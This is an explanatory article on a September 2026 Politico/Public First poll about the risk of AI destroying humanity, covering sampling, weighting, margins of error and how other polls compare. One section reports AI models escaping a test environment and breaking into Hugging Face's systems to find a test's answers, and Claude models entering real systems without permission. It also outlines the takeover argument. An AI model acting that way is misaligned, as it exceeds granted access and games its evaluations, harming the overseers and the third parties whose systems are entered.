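# The September 2026 Politico/Public First poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity

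## The poll and the events of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the news organisation Politico published a poll in which 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The 63% combines the answers "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate". Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

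The timing of this poll matters more than for most because Public First began interviewing on 13 September, during heavy news coverage of the danger the poll asked about. On 8 September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and publicly warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down, and two of his best-known rivals agreed the same day.

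### Politico and Public First

Politico began in 2007 as a news outlet covering American politics and later expanded to Europe. The German publisher Axel Springer bought it in 2021. Public First polls for Politico under a standing partnership that covers regular surveys in the United States and Britain and comparisons across major democracies, according to Public First's *How We Help Clients*. The firm is based in London, with an office in Washington. It also advises clients on policy and belongs to the British Polling Council. Its chief executive, Rachel Wolf, co-wrote the British Conservative Party's 2019 election manifesto, according to the firm's American site.

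Public First, the London polling firm, is easily confused with Public First Action, an American political group that Anthropic backs. The two have no connection, as GZERO Media (2026) pointed out in June when it reported an earlier Public First survey on AI, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The confusion would have mattered more than usual in September because Anthropic's chief executive was at the centre of the news, and anyone who mistook the pollster for the political group would conclude that an interested party had produced the numbers.

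### What it would mean for AI to destroy humanity

Surveys cover many dangers of AI, such as lost jobs, lost privacy or damage to daily life. Extinction questions are specifically about whether AI could destroy humanity. This can sound like a film plot to someone new to the subject, so it helps to explain why some researchers think it is possible.

Most of them have in mind a loss of control over AI. Engineers train a modern AI system, in part by rewarding results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it ends up pursuing can differ from what they intended. Researchers call this mismatch misalignment. It does limited harm in a system that only answers questions, but is more serious in an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks without constant supervision. Money, access to other computers and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may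 seek them whatever its task, and may work around people who try to stop it. If such systems came to exceed human abilities across the board, a stage known as superintelligence, humans might be unable to take back control, and their survival would depend on what the systems happened to be pursuing.

If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), capabilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of them, which would make the problem harder. Even without misalignment, people could use AI to make biological weapons or attack essential computer systems.

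Each step in the argument can be disputed. Critics can doubt that training produces systems with lasting goals of their own, that superintelligence is near, or that a misaligned system would be as hard to switch off as the argument assumes. A disaster caused by AI systems could also fall far short of killing everyone. The incidents of the summer of 2026 bear on only some of these doubts.

### Samples, weights and margins

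Public First conducted the poll online. Commercial online polls usually draw on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. The pollster picks a sample from the panel and then adjusts it. For a probability-based sample, by contrast, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of postal addresses, and nobody can volunteer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania uses a probability-based panel to survey Americans about AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

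Random selection is the sounder basis for describing a whole country's views, but it tends to be slow and expensive. Annenberg's survey ran from 16 June to 19 July 2026, while Public First finished its poll in three days. The shorter poll is closer to a snapshot of opinion at one time, which can be an advantage or a drawback, while a month-long survey combines answers given before and after events during that month.

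No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight it, which means counting some respondents more than others. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. The pollster then counts each of them 1.2 times and each graduate 0.8 times, so that both groups match their share of the population. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured and has population figures for, typically age, sex, education and region. If people who join survey panels spend more time online than others of the same age and education, and have read more about AI as a result, the weighted sample will still overrepresent people who have read about AI.

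If sampling chance were the only source of error, a poll's result would fall within the margin of error of the true figure 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, which gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. Weighting adds variance, because a few heavily weighted respondents can move the total, and the design effect measures this increase. Annenberg's *AI Topline* gives a design effect of 1.68 for that survey. Multiplying 2.7 points by the square root of 1.68, about 1.3, gives the 3.5 points that Annenberg published.

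Public First states a margin of error of 2.2 points. Like any margin of error, it covers only chance variation in who was sampled. A badly worded question or an unrepresentative panel can skew a result by much more, and a larger sample does not correct either problem.

### The summer's break-ins

The news surrounding the poll began on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models, data and code, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual restraints removed, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

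Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known case of AI agents devising and carrying out an attack like this by themselves. Other AI executives pressed for details, and a company spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August and called the episode a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

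On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another from its own testing of an Anthropic model. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from its own tests, this one from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then the company had searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

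Press accounts tended to describe both companies' incidents as models "breaking out". The OpenAI models did break out, but in the four cases from Anthropic's tests, somebody had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described a simulation. Human carelessness was partly to blame. Anthropic also blamed its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

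These incidents are evidence on one of the middle steps in the argument about extinction. Agents with a narrow goal did seek access in the real world that nobody had given them. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intruders and shut them out, but the incidents are much weaker evidence on whether people could stop a far more capable system.

### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

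The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported over 115 million views for the main post, and views are probably the right unit. One person can account for several views, and many of the viewers live outside the United States, so we can't tell from either figure how many American adults had heard of Coxon by the weekend.

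Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of talking up its value, although he still held a stake in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead to that. His testimony concerned what his colleagues believed and where he thought the industry was heading, and he did not allege any specific wrongdoing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

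Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident the next day, and Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the start of the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He granted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be an economic catastrophe far short of extinction, though he expected the scale of possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

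He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, a distinction missing from much of the public discussion.

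Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay that Saturday (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and said he would commit to similar outside oversight.

AI companies and their employees had raised the idea of a slowdown before September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on the AFP and Reuters news agencies, reports that in early June Anthropic had floated slowing or suspending development, that in late July Altman had talked of tapping the brakes, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the technology. In September, three competitors called for a slowdown together for the first time, four days after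 a resignation that had already drawn enormous attention.

### Did the coverage move the result?

Public First began interviewing on Sunday 13 September, the same day President Trump dismissed the warnings, so respondents who were following the news could have heard both the warnings and his dismissal. Some also encountered the subject in the poll itself, when they were asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say.

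Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, read the results as a sign that the public largely believed what AI leaders were saying. The timing and the reach of Coxon's posts fit that reading, and it may be right, but a single poll cannot show it without an earlier result for comparison. People were also uneasy about AI well before September. In June, GZERO Media reported on Public First's 15-country survey, in which slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as one of their biggest worries for the next five years, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, found majorities for an independent AI regulator in all 11 countries surveyed before the September debate began.

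Neither of those findings comes from a question about extinction, so neither can serve as the missing baseline. To separate the effect of the news from existing worry, a pollster would need to have asked a similar sample the same question before 8 September, and ideally to ask it again after the story had faded.

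## What the poll asked, what it found and how precise it is

Public First asked respondents to rate the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, with answers ranging from "almost certain" to no risk. The results below are compiled from independent reports.

| Answer | Share of US adults | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
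| Very small risk | 15% | 78% |
| No risk | 7% | 85% |
| No opinion given | about 15% | 100% |

The Express Tribune gives the shares for the three strongest answers, which add up to 63%. Landymore gives a combined 22% for the two weakest. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state news agency, splits the 22% into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none. The remaining 15% or so could not answer, according to Sputnik, so they probably chose "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, 74% (63 out of 85) saw at least a moderate risk. A poll with no "don't know" option may well get a figure closer to 74%.

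The Express Tribune and Landymore rounded the 63% up to "about two-thirds". Two-thirds is 66.7%, nearly four points too high and outside the poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points. Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report, *Anket*, wrongly puts the "moderate" answer at a third of respondents, which would bring the total to 70%. The agency's English report gives the correct 26%.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the correct figure, but "fear" is stronger than the poll's wording. Public First asked how big the risk was, and people can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. Landymore's headline, which says the majority of Americans are "terrified", exaggerates more. The 37% who chose "almost certain" or "significant" would better support a headline about fear, but they are a minority. Sputnik led with the 78% who saw any risk,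 including those who thought it small.

### Almost certain of what?

About 350 of the 2,064 respondents (17%) answered "almost certain". The reports paraphrase this answer differently, so it is less clear what these respondents were almost certain of. Landymore writes that they were almost certain AI "could wipe us all out", while Sputnik writes that they thought the danger would almost certainly come to pass.

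These beliefs are very different. Anyone who thinks a powerful enough AI would be capable of killing everyone can agree with the first, just as people can be certain that nuclear arsenals could destroy civilisation without expecting them to. The second is a forecast of human extinction. The question as reported uses both "risk", which suggests a forecast, and "could", which suggests a capability, so the 17% probably includes people of both kinds. It would be wrong to conclude that one American in six expects AI to end humanity.

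The reports give no time frame either. The Express Tribune describes a risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and even a small yearly risk accumulates. A 1% risk each year comes to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 40% over fifty, so someone who believed in that yearly risk could reasonably call the danger small for the coming decade and significant in the long run.

The reports also give no sign that Public First distinguished between AI systems acting on their own and people using AI as a weapon. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 63% therefore should not be taken as the share of Americans who worry about losing control of AI, even though most of the September news was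 about that.

### How much risk is "moderate"?

The headline figure depends heavily on the 26% who chose "moderate". Without them it would be 37%.

Words such as "moderate" have no agreed numerical value, so one respondent may use "moderate" for a one-in-three chance and another for one in fifty. A pollster can reduce the problem by printing numbers beside the words, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, did in an American survey published in 2019. On the scale in GovAI's *Appendix B*, "very unlikely" meant a chance below 5%, "unlikely" 5 to 20%, "somewhat unlikely" 20 to 40%, and so on up to "very likely", above 95%. The question also set a period of ten years.

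Sputnik reports that two Anthropic employees put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. That is "unlikely" on GovAI's scale, but someone who agreed with them might well choose "moderate" or even "significant" on Public First's. In everyday speech, the size of a risk depends on how bad the outcome is as well as how likely it is, and a 10% chance of everyone dying is enormous compared with the risks people accept in ordinary life. Public First's respondents had to express both likelihood and severity in one word. GovAI asked first about the likelihood and then about the size of the impact, and offered "moderate" only in the second question, as the midpoint between "minimal" and "catastrophic".

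The 63% probably also depends on how the answer options were spaced. If Landymore's paraphrase, "very small to no risk", follows the questionnaire, respondents had no option between "very small" and "moderate". A person who thought the chance was about 3% might find "very small" too dismissive and "moderate" too strong. A "small" option would have drawn people from both answers and probably lowered the 63%. Sputnik's wording is closer to "not large", so the gap between the options may be narrower than Landymore's paraphrase suggests.

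"Moderate" is also the middle of the five substantive answers, and people without a firm view tend to pick the middle of a scale. Some of them evidently answered "don't know" instead, but others probably chose "moderate".

The poll contains one indirect check on how seriously people meant "moderate". Since 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development, at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity but did not choose a pause. Some of them may think a pause would not work or that rival countries would ignore it. Others may have meant something mild by "moderate".

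The order of the answers could also have affected the results, because some people pick the first acceptable answer they see. In a survey that summer, AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, showed half of its sample the answers in reverse order so that this effect would roughly cancel out. If Public First showed everyone "almost certain" first, the order favoured the strongest answers.

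Earlier questions can also affect how people answer later ones. YouGov tested this in 2023. Its first poll had asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned profound risks, before asking about the end of humanity. It had also assumed that AI could end humanity. YouGov removed both features and got almost identical results. That makes it less likely that the lead-in to Public First's question changed the answers much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the answer scale, which YouGov wasn't trying to test.

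### Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings

Public First also asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so chose neither.

About 50% of adults believe that AI leaders are sincere, which is weak support for Landymore's view that the public largely believes them. The question was also about sincerity, not about whether the leaders are right. Since 63% see at least a moderate risk, at least about 13% of adults must see the risk without believing that the leaders are sincere. These people either got their worry from another source or accept the leaders' argument while doubting their sincerity.

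Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Public First had found that about half of the public thinks the leaders are sincere. If both results are right, many people must think the leaders are sincere and still distrust them.

That combination makes sense. Someone who sincerely warns that his product might kill everyone but keeps building it gives people a reason to distrust him. Respondents who think the warnings are a sales pitch have a different reason for distrust but would give Quinnipiac the same answer.

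Public First's choice between sincerity and marketing may also have been too simple for many people. In a May poll conducted by YouGov, CBS News (2026) asked respondents to say yes or no to each of several possible motives of AI companies. The poll found that 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% of adults must have said yes to both power and science. People who see such mixed motives could easily think that a chief executive believes his warning and also knows that it is good for business, but Public First's question, as reported, did not offer that answer.

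### Where the 2.2 points come from

The stated margin follows from the sample size alone, by the formula for a simple random sample. To see why the formula works, code each respondent as 1 for seeing at least a moderate risk and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the population would answer 1, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Averaging over n people picked independently divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For 2,064 people:

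1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,064) = 0.0216, or 2.2 points.

The calculation leaves out the design effect. Weighting alone contributes a factor of 1 + CV² to it, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

CBS News's May poll is an unusually close comparison because it also surveyed 2,064 adults online over three days. CBS News reported a margin of error of 2.7 points and published its formula and a description of its weights. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another. Their mean was 1 and their standard deviation 0.8, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Comparing the reported margin with the 2.16 points for a simple random sample of the same size gives (2.7 / 2.16)² = 1.56, and the small difference comes from rounding. The weighted poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300 people.

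The same calculation for other polls with a published sample size and margin shows that practice varies a good deal. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, stated margins well above the simple formula's in two online polls of likely voters, *Generic Toplines* (2026) and *AI Toplines* (2026). So did the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in its opt-in survey, *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026). HarrisX (2026) weighted its sample of 2,010 adults by up to seven traits but still stated the simple figure. The communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) described its margin of 3.0 points as adjusted for weighting, although the simple formula gives an unadjusted margin of 3.0 for its sample.

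| Poll | Sample | Stated margin | Simple formula | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HarrisX, May–June | 2,010 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Narrative Strategies, June | 1,033 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| CBS News, May | 2,064 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| AIPI, January | 2,830 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
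| Program for Public Consultation, February | about 2,000 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| AIPI, June | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Public First's figure could still be correct if its weights varied very little. A pollster can fill quotas while interviewing, for instance by closing the survey to women over 65 once enough have answered, so that the finished sample needs little adjustment. But the margin would still round to 2.2 only if the design effect were below about 1.09, which means weights with a standard deviation under 0.3. Public First most likely left the weighting out of its margin, as many commercial pollsters do.

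Correcting for this changes little. With a design effect of 1.6, the margin becomes 2.7 points and the range around the 63% is about 60% to 66%, still above half and below two-thirds. The margin is smaller for the 17% who answered "almost certain", because p(1 − p) shrinks as p moves away from one half. After the correction it is about 2 points, which gives a range of 15% to 19%.

The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. For a subgroup of 500 people, the simple formula gives 4.4 points, and a design effect of 1.6 raises that to 5.5. The difference between two such subgroups has a still larger margin of error, because both estimates are uncertain.

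Narrative Strategies makes the more basic objection that a traditional margin of error "does not strictly apply" to a non-probability sample. The formula assumes that the pollster selected people at random, with known odds, but nobody knows the odds that a given American would have joined an opt-in panel. A pollster can still calculate a margin by treating the weighted sample as random, but the result is reliable only if that assumption is reasonable.

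### Who joins an online panel

People usually join these panels for a reward. Talker Research, which sells such surveys, lists social media campaigns, affiliate networks and deals with publishers among the ways of recruiting them in its *Process + methodology*. Anyone with strong feelings about AI can vote in an open poll on a website, but YouGov's *Methodology* explains that only panel members whom the company selects can take a given survey. If Public First's supplier worked in a similar way, people worried about AI could not have sought out this poll. They could only have been more likely to join a panel, or to finish the survey once they saw its subject.

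KFF, a health policy organisation that recruits its samples at random, warns in its *Survey Methodology & Data Collection Standards* that surveys without proper safeguards may overrepresent "the most engaged or opinionated members of the public". Opinionated people favour the ends of a scale, so an excess of them would inflate the shares choosing "almost certain" and "no risk" and reduce the share choosing the answers in between.

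Suppose, as a made-up example, that people who follow AI closely make up 30% of adults but 40% of the panel, and that 75% of them see at least a moderate risk, against 55% of everyone else. The panel would then show 63% when the true figure was 61%, and the error would be larger only if the two groups' views differed more or the panel were more skewed. The bias could also lower the figure, since people who spend a lot of time online may use AI daily and find it harmless.

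Pollsters can check for this by asking questions that people in a better sample have already answered. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability-based survey, 45% of adults had heard, read or seen a great deal or a lot about AI, and 16% had not used it in the past month. If an opt-in sample gave very different answers to these questions, the pollster would know that its members were unusual in a way that matters here and could weight them accordingly.

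*New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) lists the weights for a British poll that Public First conducted for Politico in August: age combined with gender, region, and social grade, a British classification based on occupation. The list does not include past votes or interest in the subject. Public First may have used other traits in the United States. For comparison, CBS News weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote.

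Random recruitment doesn't remove the problem entirely. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 86% of the panel members whom Pew contacted in June answered its survey, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since dropped out. The people who remain may be more engaged than average. Random recruitment does let Pew measure how many of the people it invited were lost, which the operator of an opt-in panel can't do without a list of invitees.

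### Careless answers and AI respondents

People who are paid to complete a survey have a reason to rush, and some click without reading. Pollsters look for them with attention checks, which are questions that tell the respondent to choose a particular answer. AIPI also weighted its respondents by whether they had passed these checks.

How much careless respondents distort the results depends on how they click, and purely random clicking would have little effect here. With six options, each would get about 17% of random clicks, the same share that "almost certain" received, so random clickers would not change that figure. They would pull the combined total for the three strongest answers towards 50%. If 10% of the sample had clicked at random, the true share seeing at least a moderate risk would be about 64%, slightly higher than the published share.

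People who always click the first answer could distort the results more. If "almost certain" came first for everyone and 5% of the sample simply clicked it, only 12.6% of the remaining respondents sincerely chose it. If 10% did so, the sincere share drops to 7.8%, less than half of the published figure. The 63% figure would change much less, falling to 61% in the first case and 59% in the second, because most of the people it counts chose other answers. Respondents who pick the most dramatic option for fun, or to annoy the pollster, would have the same effect wherever that option appeared in the list.

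AI programs can now fill in surveys as well. Panels reward members for completed surveys, which gives dishonest members a motive to use these programs to run many accounts. Bots that click at random are fairly easy to catch. A program built on a language model is harder to catch because it gives consistent answers and passes attention checks, which test only whether the respondent has read the text.

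Such programs would probably not inflate "almost certain". An operator who wants to keep collecting rewards has good reason to avoid conspicuous answers, and "moderate" is the least conspicuous answer to this question. If 5% of the sample were programs and all of them chose "moderate", the true total for at least a moderate risk would be 61%, and the true share for "almost certain" would be nearly 18%, slightly above the published figure. Someone who wanted to manipulate the poll could instead tell the programs to choose "almost certain", which would inflate that answer just as people who always click the first option do.

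## Why other polls of 2026 give figures from 27% to 73%

Several other pollsters asked Americans in 2026 about AI and human survival, and their results differ from Public First's 63% by far more than any margin of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll got the highest figure, 73%, at the end of September. The lowest, 27%, comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports the magazine's own survey of registered voters. YouGov (2026) got 45% around the start of April. A month earlier, YouGov got 41% with a question that did not mention AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, a much broader danger than extinction.

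The table gives each question as the pollster or the press reported it.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% | 73% |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worried or not | Most |
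| Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% | 63% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% | 27% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% | 45% |
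| YouGov, 18 February–1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that "a technology" will do the same | Very 14%, somewhat 26%, not very 26%, not at all 19% | 41% |

Some of the spread may reflect real changes in opinion, since the three highest results came out after the September warnings. But the results could vary this much even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose every American had a specific probability of extinction in mind. Each question would then set a threshold, and the pollster would count the people whose probability was above it.

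A poll's result can depend heavily on how likely someone must think extinction is to be counted. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%, because many people gave much higher numbers. About 13% said there was no chance at all. From these answers, a question that counted everyone above zero would get about 87%, and one that counted everyone above 15% would get about half. Getting Public First's 63% would require a cutoff below 15%, and getting The Argument's 27% would require one well above 15%.

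This picture is rough, because people don't have exact probabilities in mind and their beliefs may have changed since 2023. But it explains how polls of the same public can give both a minority and a large majority without any of them being wrong.

### A person who puts the risk at 5%

Take a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Plenty of specialists would agree with her. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, as Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report. (That question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power.)

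Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity may answer differently depending on the question. If Quinnipiac asks how concerned they are that AI could potentially threaten human survival, they may say "very concerned", because 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. Quinnipiac would then count them in its 73%. On Public First's scale, they may find "very small" too weak for a one-in-twenty chance of everybody dying and choose "moderate", which would put them in the 63%. But if The Argument asks whether AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, they would say no, because they think extinction is unlikely.

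The same person can answer every poll truthfully and be counted by one pollster as worried about extinction and by another as not expecting it.

A question with a time limit would make her seem even less worried. If her 5% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, she would put the chance for the next ten years at about 0.7%, and could reasonably answer "not at all likely". Printed labels like GovAI's also affect the answers. Kestin and Soares gave a questionnaire to the audience of a talk on AI extinction at Harvard in March 2026. On that questionnaire, her 5% would have been "unlikely" and 4% "very unlikely or impossible".

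### Concern and likelihood

In April 2023 YouGov asked the same sample about both concern and likelihood. It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. This two-point gap is much smaller than the example suggests.

The answer scale may matter more. Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked how likely AI was to cause extinction and offered "slightly likely" below "moderately likely". It estimated that 22% of adults considered extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. Someone who thought the danger was real but remote could choose "slightly likely" and would not be counted in the 22%. On YouGov's scale, the mildest positive answer was "somewhat likely", which probably attracted many people with that view. The two questions also had different time limits, so the gap can't be attributed to the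 scale alone.

The Argument's 27% is low even for a question about likelihood. Such questions have also produced majorities, judging by the headline of Android Central (2025), which reported that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. YouGov conducted that poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If both results are right, at least a tenth of respondents called both statements likely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a less intelligent machine could still be deadly, but it is odd to expect both. People who rate scenarios one at a time may be inclined to call each of them "somewhat likely".

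The Argument's headline blurs the distinction between likely and possible. The 27% said extinction was likely, but the headline describes them as thinking AI "could" end humanity. Many of the other voters probably think that too.

### "Could", "will" and "by when"

Quinnipiac's wording is very easy to agree with because the danger "could potentially" arise and would only "threaten" survival. A person who expects humanity to survive can still be concerned. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause the end" of the human race, which excludes outcomes in which humanity survives. Public First's wording falls between these because it combines "could" with "destroy".

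Comparing each pollster's extinction question with its other questions about AI shows the effect. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. Six months later, 73% were concerned when asked about human survival, and again 38% were very concerned. Respondents were therefore almost as concerned about a threat to the species as about AI as a whole. In YouGov's April poll, between 65% and 81% were concerned about each of fifteen other harms, including deepfakes and biased decisions, but only 45% were concerned about the end of the human race. The September news may have raised Quinnipiac's second figure, but the mild wording "could potentially threaten" probably raised it too.

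None of the reports of the 2026 polls mentions a time limit, so time limits probably don't explain why these polls disagree, but they do affect what the figures mean. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 9% considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50. When YouGov asked about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

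Pollsters can also specify what happens in the meantime. Kestin and Soares told their Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates. For example, a person who expects governments to step in could put the risk at 5% overall but at 30% if nobody does.

### Middle answers and people with no opinion

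Quinnipiac and YouGov both offered four answers, two on the concerned side and two on the other, so people in between had to pick a side. Public First offered a middle answer, "moderate", and its 63% includes the people who chose it. If half of them had chosen a lower answer instead, the figure would have been 50%.

How pollsters treat people without an opinion explains a good deal of the difference. YouGov's online questionnaire offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it. About 15% gave no opinion to Public First, but only about 2% gave none on human survival in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac mentions an answer that some respondents "volunteer", which suggests that an interviewer read out the options, and people rarely volunteer that they don't know.

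Leaving these people out changes the picture:

| Poll | Published figure | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% | 74% |
| Public First, September | 63% | 74% |
| YouGov, March–April | 45% | 54% |
| YouGov, February–March, any technology | 41% | 48% |

If undecided people are assumed to split like everyone else, the ten-point gap between Public First and Quinnipiac disappears. That assumption may be wrong, since people without a view could lean towards the milder answers. Even so, the two September polls look much more alike than their headline figures suggest.

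### Naming AI or offering a list

YouGov's figure for concern that any technology will end the human race was 41%, four points below its 45% for AI a month later. The figure for any technology should be the higher one, because it includes AI. Chance could explain the four-point gap, but 41% is still strangely low, because nuclear weapons are a technology too, and in 2023, 66% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Most people evidently respond to the danger a question names and don't think through everything that "technology" could include.

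The 2023 poll showed this effect within a single sample. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it asked about specific causes, the figure was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war. Extinction from one cause cannot be more probable than extinction from any cause, and YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The effect was small for AI, at 46%, only three points above the general figure, perhaps because AI was a less vivid cause than war.

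Making people choose between threats lowers AI's share. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 16% chose robots or AI and 55% chose nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. AI's share can therefore fall from the mid-forties when people rate each threat to 4% when they name only the worst one.

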